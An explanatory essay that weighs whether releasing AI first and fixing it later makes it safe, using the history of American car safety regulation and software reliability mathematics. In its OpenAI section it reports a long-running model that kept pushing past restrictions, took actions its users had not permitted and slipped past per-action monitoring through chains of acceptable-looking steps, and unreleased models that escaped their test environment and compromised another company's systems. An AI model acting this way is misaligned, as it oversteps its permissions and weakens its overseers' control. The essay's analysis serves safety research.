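# Does releasing first and fixing later make a technology safe? Car safety as a test for AI

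## The claim that AI becomes safe by release and repair

Deploy-then-fix is the practice of putting a technology into use and correcting its faults as they cause harm. American cars became safer in roughly this way over a century, and some AI developers expect the same of their products. In their version, called iterative deployment, a company releases AI systems in successive steps, watches what goes wrong in real use and applies the lessons to the next system. Deploy-then-fix depends on the testable claim that the process converges, meaning that the rate of serious harm keeps falling towards a low level as use accumulates, even though new versions keep arriving.

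### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has made this case publicly several times. An early version is its 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI described there as AI systems generally smarter than humans. The company wanted to deploy weaker systems first to avoid a "one shot to get it right" situation later. It argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made planning in a vacuum very difficult, and that "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration" would work better. It also argued that gradual release would give people and governments time to adapt and write rules while the stakes were still fairly low.

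Two years later OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* added a premise about how AI progresses. OpenAI wrote that it used to picture AGI as a sudden moment, when systems that solved toy problems would give way to systems that changed the world. On that view, developers can only prepare for the jump by treating today's systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to call for. OpenAI's example was GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose full version it at first held back. OpenAI now saw the first AGI as one point along a series of steadily more useful systems. In such a series, the faults of the current system are a guide to the faults of the next, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

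In the same document, OpenAI set limits on this approach, saying that some future models might carry risks "unacceptable even relative to benefits". It said it would probably test such models in secure settings, and might then release them only to trusted users or into constrained environments, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. It also warned that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. This is a large concession, because the method depends on lessons from one model applying to the next. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), called iterative deployment one of the most important things the company had figured out, but added that it was not OpenAI's only safety strategy. He expected periods in which AI developers and governments would have to solve serious safety problems together before going further.

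Within months the limits applied to a real model. In September 2026, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its internal policy for grading dangerous capabilities. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level, and the company said it needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had by then begun to release some models first to selected partners and to slow the release of others, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), though neither company was stopping. In practice, then, holders of the thesis now follow a narrower rule than "release and see", releasing widely where they think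 the harm will be small enough to learn from.

### A failure found in use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) provides the best recent evidence for the thesis. The company had trained a general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods, and it was capable enough to disprove a well-known conjecture in geometry. When a limited number of people inside OpenAI used the model under monitoring, they saw unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had not caught. Earlier models had tended to stop and report back when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes did things its users had not permitted. OpenAI's existing controls mostly examined actions one at a time, so they could miss a series of steps that each looked acceptable but led to a result nobody would have approved.

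OpenAI paused access. Its researchers turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. They then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and the researchers judged all the misbehaviour they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

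This case fits the thesis, because users found a fault that tests had missed, and the fault became a test for later models. OpenAI also found that when a model improved on tests built from real incidents, it behaved more safely in actual use, which is the evidence a sceptic would most want to see. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

The case is weaker as evidence about release to the public. The users were insiders with no wish to misuse the model, and OpenAI could cut off all of them at once. OpenAI also noticed and diagnosed the failures, chose the repair and graded the result itself. It published no failure rate per hour of use, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer the model became. Several weeks without incident is also a short trial for a model with few users. Convergence requires harm to fall across a series of models, which one successful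 repair cannot show.

A model can also cause harm outside the company before it is released. In the same month, Axios reported, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models under test had got out of their controlled environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, another AI company. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It had never before paused any of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Iterative deployment is mainly a policy about release, so it is less useful against harm that occurs before release.

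### Who has to prove what

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, took part in the decisions about GPT-2. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported his objections to the 2025 statement. Brundage denied that the caution over GPT-2 had anything to do with a belief in sudden AGI. OpenAI had released that model in increments and shared what it learned at each step, which is what the company now recommends. He worried more that if OpenAI's staff come to remember GPT-2 as a false alarm, the burden of proof will fall on whoever wants to delay a release. They would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". Brundage called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced systems. Such evidence would also be hard to gather before release, since OpenAI itself says that much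 of it appears only in use.

The best reply relies on the same fact. If only use can show that a system is safe, a developer who must show this before anyone uses it can never release anything useful. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objected that rules relying on testing before release presume that regulators can determine a system's risk without observing how it behaves. OpenAI can also cite its own words and conduct. It said in the 2025 statement that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and Altman has since promised "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty". The company's decision not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it confirmed on 28 September 2026, is hard to reconcile with "just keep shipping". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company withheld the model because it had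 fallen short on safety.

It answers Brundage about OpenAI's intentions in one month of 2026, but it does less to address the burden of proof, because OpenAI set the standard, measured its own model against it and remains free to lower it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, takes a middle position. It holds that policy should draw on modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as well as on harms already observed. It also calls for a system for reporting harm after release, since even perfectly designed policies will not prevent every bad outcome. A regulator who followed the report could demand serious evidence before a release without demanding proof.

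### Whether the steps are small enough

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disputed the premise that AI progress is continuous. Though he did not expect AGI to arrive overnight, he argued that old precautions can stop working, or stop matching the new threats, from one model to the next, and that several past OpenAI models had already felt like breaks of this kind. AI abilities are also growing exponentially, so a developer who waits for visible effects before responding will respond too late. He argued that the worst changes are likely to come together, because the abilities that defeat a safeguard are often the same ones that make its failure dangerous.

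He also drew a different lesson from GPT-2. The fears look silly now, but nobody knew that in 2019, and the purpose of a staged release is to find out whether such fears are justified while the maker can still switch the system off. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little, but Trager was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little from one another.

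Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the fullest defence of continuity, the assumption that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. It argues that large jumps are rare in the history of technology, and that making AI models bigger has so far seldom produced sudden leaps on broad measures of ability. If this is right, safety methods need only work for systems somewhat more capable than today's.

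DeepMind attaches two caveats to this argument. Developers still need foresight, and progress that is smooth relative to the inputs may not be smooth over time. If research effort speeds up, capabilities could advance greatly within months while still rising smoothly relative to inputs. People need weeks or years to notice a harm, trace it and change something. So the argument could be entirely correct and still leave too little time for repairs between one system and the next.

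Smooth growth in general ability can also hide abrupt changes in particular behaviours. For example, OpenAI's long-running model did not give up at a barrier as its predecessors mostly had, and tests designed for shorter tasks did not detect the difference. Mowshowitz could cite this as a precaution that stopped matching the threat, while OpenAI could reply that it caught the mismatch in time. They disagree less than this suggests, because Mowshowitz supported iterative deployment for the models of the day, provided that developers use it partly to "figure out when to stop". In August 2026 OpenAI did hold back its largest planned training run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

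### Why cars are a useful test

Arguments about what might happen with AI will not settle whether release and repair makes it safe, but the history of another technology can at least constrain them. Both sides already cite cars. Fortune (2023) quoted Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who argued that societies can manage AI as they managed earlier frightening inventions: "We didn’t ban cars". He then listed what people did instead, including speed limits, safety standards, driving licences and drunk-driving laws. These are all public rules, so his example supports release combined with regulation, which is a different claim from the one that makers will learn from use and repair their own products.

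*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) takes its title from *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry, and from AUC, a standard measure of a classifier's accuracy. It argues, as OpenAI does, that people can judge safety only in the context of use, and concludes that regulation should make companies better at noticing harm and acting on it. In August 2026 the investor David Sacks dismissed proposals for an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers, and predicted long queues of models awaiting approval. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) replied that most people are glad somebody licenses drivers and inspects cars.

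Cars come up often in this debate, and they suit the question for three reasons. First, manufacturers sold cars for decades before any federal safety law, so there is a long period in which release came first. According to Imbue, an AI company, the first American speed limit dates from 1901, and road deaths more than tripled between 1915 and 1925. Second, each fatal crash has a date, a place and a victim, so statisticians can count the deaths and divide them by the miles people drove. Third, engineers and officials made cars safer one change at a time, so historians can ask who noticed each problem and how long the remedy took.

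Test results generalise less reliably for AI models than for cars, which weakens the comparison. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) points out that a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed, because engineers know which physical quantities decide the result. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI models, so a good test score guarantees little about how a model will behave in other conditions. This favours iterative deployment by making experience in use more valuable, but it also makes it harder to know that a repair has worked.

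Federal regulation of car safety began with the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which Congress passed unanimously and which set up the agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The agency's main power was to issue safety standards, binding performance rules that every new car must meet before it goes on sale. A standard had to be practicable, objective and necessary for safety, with cost a secondary concern. Congress meant the standards to be technology-forcing, which means they would require safety features that makers would not otherwise have supplied. Congress also let the agency oversee recalls, "almost as an afterthought", according to Mashaw and Harfst's 2017 history of the agency, *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*. In a recall, the maker must notify owners of a defect, meaning a fault in cars already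 sold that creates an unreasonable safety risk, and repair it. Since 1974 the repair has had to be free. The lawmakers of 1966 relied on standards and expected little from recalls, because faulty equipment seemed to cause only a tiny share of crashes.

### The steps from harm to repair

Standards and recalls both come from a feedback loop, in which harm leads to a repair and then to a check on the repair. The table compares a typical sequence for cars with OpenAI's July 2026 case.

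| Step | Cars | OpenAI's long-running model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A crash injures or kills someone | The model does something its users had not permitted |
| Record | Police, a hospital or an insurer writes it down | Staff notice it during monitored use |
| Cause | Investigators separate the car's part from the driver's and the road's | Researchers find, among other things, that the model loses track of instructions in long sessions |
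| Decision | A maker, a regulator or a court decides that something must change | OpenAI pauses access |
| Repair | The maker changes a part or a design | OpenAI retrains the model and monitors whole sessions |
| Spread | Owners bring cars in for repair, or replace them with newer ones | Every user gets the new safeguards when access returns |
| Check | Analysts compare deaths per mile before and after | Researchers replay old failures and watch for new ones |

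OpenAI ran all seven steps within one company and on one system. With cars, different organisations carry out the steps, some of which have reason to resist the others, and the repair has to reach millions of privately owned vehicles. A breakdown at any step stops the steps after it. If nobody records a harm, nobody looks for its cause, and a good repair saves few lives if few owners receive it. Even when every step works, the technology does not become safe if new faults arrive faster than people can fix the old ones, or if a single failure does damage that no later repair can undo.

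## When repeated repair lowers risk

Whether repairs remove faults faster than new ones appear is partly arithmetic. Engineers who assess critical software, such as the programs that shut down a nuclear reactor, have worked on this question since the early 1970s. They call a flaw in the design a "fault" and each occasion when it makes the system go wrong a "failure", so one fault can cause many failures.

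### An upper limit on the failure rate

The result most directly relevant to releasing first and fixing later is in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996). It showed that the average failure rate after a period of use cannot exceed a limit that depends only on the length of that period and the number of faults at the start. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) repeats the short proof and then extends it.

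Suppose a fault causes an average of r failures per hour of use, at random times, and engineers remove it after the first failure. The probability that the fault remains after T hours is the probability that it has not yet caused a failure, which is exp(-rT). The fault adds r to the failure rate if it remains and nothing if it is gone, so its expected contribution is r·exp(-rT).

This product is small at both extremes. A frequent fault has almost certainly struck already, while a very rare one is probably still there but hardly ever strikes. To find the peak, differentiate with respect to r, which gives (1 - rT)·exp(-rT). That is zero when r = 1/T, and putting 1/T back into the product gives 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. So no fault can contribute more than 1/(eT) on average, however often it strikes. After a million hours of use, the contributions look like this:

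| How often the fault strikes | Chance that it is still there | Expected failures it adds per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| Once per 100,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.5 |
| Once per 250,000 hours | 1.8% | 73 |
| Once per million hours | 37% | 368 |
| Once per 10 million hours | 90% | 90 |
| Once per 100 million hours | 99% | 10 |

With N faults, the limits add up to N/(eT). A product that starts with 50 faults and runs for a million hours will have an expected failure rate of at most 50/(2.718 × 1,000,000), or about one failure per 54,000 hours. The true rate is probably lower, because the limit is reached only if all 50 faults cause failures at the worst possible rate. Bishop and Bloomfield later derived a less pessimistic limit in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, based on evidence that faults differ widely in how often they cause failures.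 Both limits are averages, though, so an individual product can fail more often.

The formula can be used without knowing how often each fault causes a failure, or even how many failures have occurred. But the limit falls slowly, because halving it takes twice as much use. Under American and European aviation rules, catastrophic failures should occur no more than once per billion flight hours, according to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022). With 50 faults, the formula would guarantee that rate only after about 18 billion hours. Less use is needed if few of the faults are dangerous. Bishop and Bloomfield cite some safety-related systems in which only 3 to 10% of faults were dangerous. With five dangerous faults instead of 50, the limit after a million hours is one dangerous failure per 540,000 hours.

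### What convergence requires

The proof makes strong assumptions. Pai (2002) points out in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* that most models of the period shared them. No real product meets all of them, but weaker assumptions are enough for convergence.

| Assumption in the proof | What is enough for convergence | Cost of falling short of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| People notice and trace every failure | They trace at least some fixed share p of the failures from every fault | The limit rises to N/(epT) |
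| Repair is immediate | The delay D stays short compared with total use | A fault causes about rD more failures |
| Repairs bring no new faults | Each repair brings fewer than one new fault on average (k below 1) | The total to find rises to N/(1-k) |
| The pattern of use is stable | Use changes slowly enough for past experience to stay relevant | The limit holds only for the old pattern |
| Nobody replaces the product | Later versions bring ever fewer new faults per hour of use | Each version's new faults start again at T = 0 |

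If people trace only a share p of failures, a fault survives T hours with probability exp(-prT). Its expected contribution is then r·exp(-prT), which has a maximum of 1/(epT) by the same steps as before. Bishop and Bloomfield reached another form of this result by assuming that people correct a fault only after it has caused d failures, where d is 1/p. When people trace one failure in ten, the 50 faults can cause a failure as often as every 5,400 hours on average.

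A high average p can be misleading. Suppose people trace every failure from 45 of the faults but only one in a hundred from the other five. The average across all 50 is about 90%, yet the limit is one failure per 5,000 hours, and the five obscure faults account for more than nine-tenths of it. More use will not make a particular kind of failure rarer if nobody ever traces it to its cause.

Delay in repair matters most for common faults. Let D be the hours of use, across all users, between the failure that reveals a fault and the arrival of the repair. The long-run limit hardly changes, becoming N/(e(T - D)), but the fault causes about rD more failures before it is repaired. If a product is used for a million hours a day and a repair takes two weeks, a fault that causes one failure per 10,000 hours will typically appear within the first 15 minutes, then cause about 1,400 more failures before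 the repair arrives. Heavy use therefore reveals faults sooner, but it also leads to more failures when repairs are slow.

Repairs can also introduce new faults, as when airbags injured some of the people they were meant to protect. If each repair introduces k new faults on average, repairing N faults creates kN more, repairing those creates k²N, and so on. For k below 1, the total N + kN + k²N + … is N/(1-k). Fifty original faults become 100 when k is 0.5, and 500 when k is 0.9. Using this total in the original limit would be somewhat too optimistic, because faults introduced later have had less than T hours to appear. When k reaches 1, each repair replaces one fault with another on average, so the series has no finite sum, and the failure rate falls only if the new faults happen to cause failures less often than the old ones.

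Machine learning, where a system learns its behaviour from data, gives reason to worry about k. Bishop and colleagues warn that when such systems are repaired, the failure rate may rise and fall with no clear downward trend. An engineer can fix ordinary software by changing a few lines, but retraining a model changes many of its internal values together, so repairing one behaviour can disturb others. This also violates Bishop and Bloomfield's assumption that removing one fault leaves the others as they were.

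The assumption of stable use is just as fragile. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) showed how to recalculate the limit when the parts of a program start running more or less often, but this requires knowing the program's parts and the new pattern of use. *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* (Bishop) found that the inputs that trigger a fault often lie close together. Even when use is stable, a system whose inputs change slowly may therefore run for a long time before it reaches the inputs that reveal a serious fault. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) concludes that treating each trial as independent of the last can make safety estimates "extremely optimistic". Attackers break the assumption of stable use altogether,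 because a fault that ordinary users would meet once in ten million hours is one that attackers can trigger every day.

### How much credit a repair deserves

A regulator usually has to judge one product after one failure, without knowing how many faults it contains. Littlewood and Wright studied this problem in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (1997), after one of them took part in discussions about software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The software had to be shown, with 99% confidence, to fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. An assessor who starts with no opinion about its reliability needs 4,602 correct responses in a row. If the software fails before then, engineers must repair the fault, and the assessor must decide how long the next test should be.

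One proposal was to treat the repaired program as new and set the same test again. Littlewood and Wright showed that this can be too lenient, even though it gives no credit for the correct responses before the failure, because an early failure is evidence against the whole program and perhaps against its makers. By their calculation, a program that fails on its 1,000th demand should next have to pass 5,635 in a row, and one that fails on its first demand should have to pass 6,634. The next test can be shorter than the original only if the failure comes after demand 2,033. Littlewood and Wright preferred to require a certain probability of getting through a given number of future demands without failure, and on that basis the next test is always longer. They also noted that if a regulator keeps repeating the same test, even an unrepaired program will eventually pass by luck.

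These calculations treat the program as no more reliable after the repair than before it, even if the repair was perfect. Littlewood and Wright defended this as the cautious assumption because nobody knows how much the removed fault had contributed to the failure rate. Individual software faults differ in frequency by several orders of magnitude, so engineers may have removed one that would hardly ever have caused another failure. An imperfect repair could make the program worse by any amount, and Littlewood and Wright admitted that their model was not cautious enough to allow for this. The approach is still in use. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), the reliability that an assessor can guarantee rises with each success and falls with each failure.

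This seems to contradict Bishop and Bloomfield, for whom every repair helps, but the two results assume that the assessor knows different things. If a product is known to have exactly 50 faults, removing one leaves 49, which is better. If the number is only a guess, a failure also suggests that the guess was too low. Bishop and Bloomfield accept that their limit is invalid once more faults have appeared than the N they assumed, and they had no standard method for revising N as evidence came in.

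Littlewood and Wright's caution is reasonable for rare failures but excessive when the same failure happens thousands of times, because engineers can then measure what share of the problems one fault causes. OpenAI's repair of its long-running model is closer to the reactor case. OpenAI tested the new safeguards against known misbehaviour by replaying old incidents, but this could not show how much of the total risk that misbehaviour had represented. Showing that would require a known amount of new use without failures.

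### New versions

A new version may lack its predecessor's faults, but it usually has some of its own. If it brings M new faults and people use it for T hours before the next version replaces it, the upper limit on the failure rate from those faults is M/(eT) at the end of its life. If every version has 50 new faults and gets a million hours of use, that limit is one failure per 54,000 hours for every version. For the limit to keep falling, each version must bring fewer new faults than the last or get more use.

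A good record for the old version is weak evidence about the new one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, considered an assessor who knows that the old system fails with probability q per demand and has confidence c that the new system is no worse. In the worst case, the new system's expected probability of failure is 1 - (1 - q)c. If q is one in 1,000 and c is 90%, this is about 10%, because the assessor allows a 10% chance that the new system is worse, and in the worst case it would then fail every time. Even an assessor who was certain that the new system is no worse could claim only that it is as reliable as the old one.

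The same lesson holds in less extreme cases. Strigini (2025) imagined that 90% of new airliner models crash at most once in ten million flights, while 10% crash once in a hundred. A passenger who knows only that a model is newly certified would have about a one in 1,000 chance of crashing, with nearly all of that risk coming from the few bad designs. Safe operation under close watch lowers the risk by making it less likely that the model is one of the bad designs.

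Throwing away all earlier evidence would be just as wrong. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how much a self-driving car's record in autumn and winter should count in spring and summer. With an assessor 90% confident that the summer conditions were no more dangerous, a thousand winter scenarios without a failure counted as much as about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving added less and less. The car itself stayed the same in this example. The researchers also count software updates and retraining as changes of context, but left them for future work.

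Releasing a technology in stages can limit the risk while evidence builds up. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor is initially 92% sure that a system has no dangerous fault. After any period without an accident, the assessor can be 95% sure of avoiding one during five times as much further use. If the maker adds vehicles at a steady rate, a safe first year supports slightly less than another year and a half of operation, because the growing fleet reaches that amount of use sooner. An accident invalidates this assurance, and so does an upgrade, unless the maker can show that it has not made the system less safe. Collecting the evidence again after each update is hardly practical for cars, because proving a low death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) concludes that repeating full road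 trials for each periodic update would probably be unaffordable.

Wide release can expose an AI system's common faults quickly. If people use a chatbot for a million hours a day, nearly every fault that occurs more often than once per 200,000 hours will appear within a day. One full-time tester would need about 500 years to put in that many hours. If users report these faults and the developer repairs them quickly, the common ones should not last long.

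But frequent new models bring new faults. If the developer replaces the chatbot every 60 days, each version gets 60 million hours of use. With 50 new faults per version, the limit on the failure rate at the end of that time is one failure per 3.3 million hours. With 5,000, it is one per 33,000 hours. Nobody knows which number of faults is closer to the truth. Engineers can estimate the number of faults in ordinary software from features of its code, but a trained model has no comparable list of parts to inspect, and it may be unclear where one fault ends and another begins. The case for iterative deployment therefore depends heavily on whether lessons from one model reduce the number of new faults in the next. Tests built from past failures help keep old faults from returning, but they protect less against kinds of failure that nobody has seen.

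### Frequency and severity

Bishop and Bloomfield's formula gives an upper limit on how often failures happen, but doesn't account for how much harm they do. Multiplying each fault's contribution by the harm it does per failure gives a limit on expected losses. If 49 faults cost $1,000 per failure and one costs $10 billion, then after a million hours that limit is about two cents an hour for the 49 together and about $3,700 an hour for the other one. A developer could repair all 49 and report a steep fall in failures, yet leave almost all of the expected loss.

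More use also lowers the limit for the fault that does serious harm, but only because by then the fault has either caused a failure and been repaired or proved rare. When people learn of faults only through harm, each repair follows at least one harmful failure. Bishop and colleagues point out that monitoring can reduce the number of accidents by revealing faults through near misses. Such warnings are essential when the harm is irreversible, because a repair made after the first failure cannot prevent the harm already done.

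## Recording the harm

The formulas for convergence need a count of failures and the amount of use that produced them, which statisticians call exposure. For cars, exposure is usually miles driven, and for AI it might be hours of use or tasks completed. American officials took decades to collect both figures for cars. AI developers already hold much of the equivalent data, but outsiders see very little of it.

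### How crash records grew

Ford started its moving assembly line in 1913, but the United States had no national record of individual fatal crashes until 1975. For about six decades of mass motoring, nobody could look up which models people had died in across the country, or how. Officials had compiled annual totals from death certificates long before 1975, but totals cannot distinguish dangerous cars from dangerous roads. The first federal safety standards took effect in 1968, seven years before researchers had a national record of fatal crashes to test them with.

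In the 1950s and 1960s, the Automotive Crash Injury Research project, based at Cornell University, gathered reports from police and doctors in cooperating states on crashes that had injured someone. The reports let its staff identify which parts of a car caused injuries, and they found that people thrown out of a car were much more likely to die than people who stayed inside. Because the project covered only injury crashes, its data could not show how often cars crashed or whether driving was becoming safer.

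The 1975 census, now called the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), is the main evidence on whether American cars are getting safer. For each fatal crash, a state employee combines the police report, licence and registration records, death certificate, toxicology results and ambulance reports in a standard form. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that this takes three to five hours per crash, for about 38,000 crashes a year. The agency pays the states only about $7.1 million a year towards the labour, or less than $200 per crash.

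Most crashes kill nobody, so in 1979 NHTSA added a random sample of crashes reported to the police, which investigators examined in detail. Two later samples now do this work, one coding large numbers of police reports and the other sending investigators to fewer crashes. Each kind of record answers a different question:

| Record | What it covers | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
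| Cornell's injury file (1950s and 1960s) | Injury crashes in cooperating states | Which parts of a car hurt people | National rates |
| FARS (from 1975) | Every fatal crash on public roads | Trends in deaths, and whether a safety feature prevents them | Crashes that kill nobody |
| Sample of police-reported crashes (from 1979) | A random selection, studied in depth | How injuries happen, and roughly how many there are | Rare defects, and crashes nobody reports |
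| Owner complaints | Whatever owners choose to tell NHTSA | Possible defects, sometimes before anyone is hurt | How common a problem is |
| Early-warning reports (from 2003) | Claims, complaints and repairs known to the maker | Models or parts with unusually many problems | The cause |

### The Firestone tires

Congress created the last of these records after the others had failed. In the 1990s the treads of some Firestone tires began to peel off at high speed, often on Ford Explorers, which then rolled over. In July 1998 an analyst at the insurer State Farm told NHTSA about 21 such cases, and the agency did not act. Ford began replacing the tires in Saudi Arabia and other countries in 1999, but no law required it to tell American regulators. NHTSA did not open an investigation until May 2000, after a Houston television station broadcast the story and owners' complaints multiplied. Firestone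 recalled 14.4 million tires that August. NHTSA eventually linked 271 deaths to the tires.

FARS included many of these deaths but listed them as rollovers, because it does not record who made a tire. Firestone's employees were best placed to see the pattern because the company had the damage claims. Ford's chief executive told Congress that Ford practically had to pry that data out of Firestone's hands.

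Congress responded in November 2000 with the TREAD Act. NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002), the rule that put it into effect, requires larger makers to report every claim against them for a death or injury in the United States, and claims over deaths abroad if they sell a similar product in the US. They must also report how many property damage claims, complaints, warranty claims and internal field reports they have received about specified parts. The smallest makers report only deaths. A separate provision covers safety campaigns abroad, such as Ford's in Saudi Arabia.

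These makers must also report how many vehicles of each model and year they produced, so NHTSA can compare complaints with the number of vehicles. A hundred brake complaints suggest a more serious problem in a model that sold 5,000 than in one that sold 500,000. The rule also required three years of past warranty claims and field reports, which gave the agency a baseline from the start.

The system is slow, though. Manufacturers report each quarter and now have 60 days after the quarter ends to file, so a death claim from early January may not reach NHTSA until the end of May. NHTSA treats some of the information as confidential, which limits what outsiders can find. Someone also has to notice the pattern, which the agency failed to do for years with a deadly General Motors ignition switch.

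### How one evaluation works

Complaints and claims can point to a fault, but showing that a remedy works requires a comparison. NHTSA has made such comparisons since 1975, and by 2014 it had evaluated nearly every life-saving feature carmakers had introduced since about 1960. One of these is electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid. *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control* (Kahane, 2014) estimates how many fatal crashes the feature prevents.

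Kahane began with 59 car models that had gained stability control. For each model, he used up to three model years immediately before the change and up to three immediately after it. This made the cars in the two groups much alike, and their buyers were probably similar too. One model had gained airbags designed for rollovers at the same time, so he left it out of the rollover analysis because he could not have separated the two effects.

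He then counted two kinds of fatal crashes involving these models in FARS. The first were rollovers, which often begin with a skid and which stability control ought to prevent. The second, used as controls, were crashes that stability control could hardly affect, such as those where another vehicle hit a parked car, or where the driver was not at fault on a dry road.

| Cars | Fatal rollovers | Control crashes | Rollovers per 100 control crashes |
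|---|---|---|---|
| Last years without stability control | 353 | 1,437 | 24.6 |
| First years with it | 98 | 986 | 9.9 |

Fatal rollovers fell by 72%, but that overstates the benefit of stability control. Control crashes, which stability control could hardly have prevented, fell too, by 31%, probably because the newer cars had been on the road for less time. If rollovers had fallen only by the same proportion, there would have been about 242. There were 98, a reduction of 59.5% (95% confidence interval 49% to 68%). Nobody knows how many miles these cars had covered, so the control crashes stand in for mileage. A group of cars driven half as much should have had about half as many crashes of both kinds.

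The other results fit how the feature works. Kahane found no significant effect on fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, where the driver has usually not lost control of the car. He found a 31% fall in other fatal single-vehicle crashes. An NHTSA report three years earlier had estimated a 47% fall in collisions with fixed objects. Kahane called that figure implausibly high and attributed it to too little data. Stability control had been on sale in America since the 1998 model year, so the agency needed more than a decade to get a stable estimate, even with a complete census of deaths.

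*The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on fatal crash rates* disputes how far such results apply to the whole country. Early buyers may have been unusually careful, and drivers may take more risks once they trust the feature. It found, in national data from 1991 to 2021, that the relevant kinds of crash were mostly becoming rarer before stability control arrived and declined more slowly afterwards. This is a reasonable objection to multiplying Kahane's percentages by the number of cars on the road. It is a weaker objection to the percentages themselves, because Kahane compared nearly identical cars, while many other things affect a national trend. Both sides can use the same public records to make their case.

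Each step of the method relies on standardised records. Kahane could sort cars by model and year because each has an identification number that the police write down. He could combine crashes from every state because FARS uses one definition of a road death (within 30 days of the crash) and one set of codes for what happened. He also needed a denominator, which the control crashes supplied. If any one of these had been missing, the figures 353 and 98 would have had no clear meaning.

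### Fewer staff and later data

These records need continual upkeep, and the agency responsible for them has shrunk. Reuters reported that NHTSA was shrinking from 772 employees to 555 as staff accepted payments to leave (Claims Journal, 2025). It had 554 in January 2026, down from a peak of 790 in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* shows funded posts falling from 590 to 544, but only because 59 posts move to a fund shared across the transport department.

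Future funding is less clear. Congress provided an extra $150 million for crash data in 2025 and again in 2026. The 2027 request contains no such supplement, though NHTSA still expects to spend $98 million of the earlier money that year. NHTSA has not itemised its ordinary data spending for 2027 because Congress must first renew the law that authorises it.

The data is also arriving later. NHTSA released the 2024 census on 1 April 2026, 15 months after the year ended. In *USDOT claims record low traffic deaths*, written for the advocacy group Smart Growth America, Robertson (2026) complained that the delay used to be less than a year. Fourteen of the 24 comments NHTSA received on FARS raised the same problem. The agency's estimate of the work involved has risen from 107,209 to 152,211 hours a year, partly because state offices keep losing trained staff. Car designs change slowly enough for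 data this old to remain useful, but much of the equivalent data on AI would describe models that developers had already replaced.

### What AI has so far

The most accessible records of harm from AI are public databases. A nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database, where anyone can submit a case. Volunteer editors check and publish the cases, usually with links to news stories. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that automatically searches news reports and groups the articles about each event.

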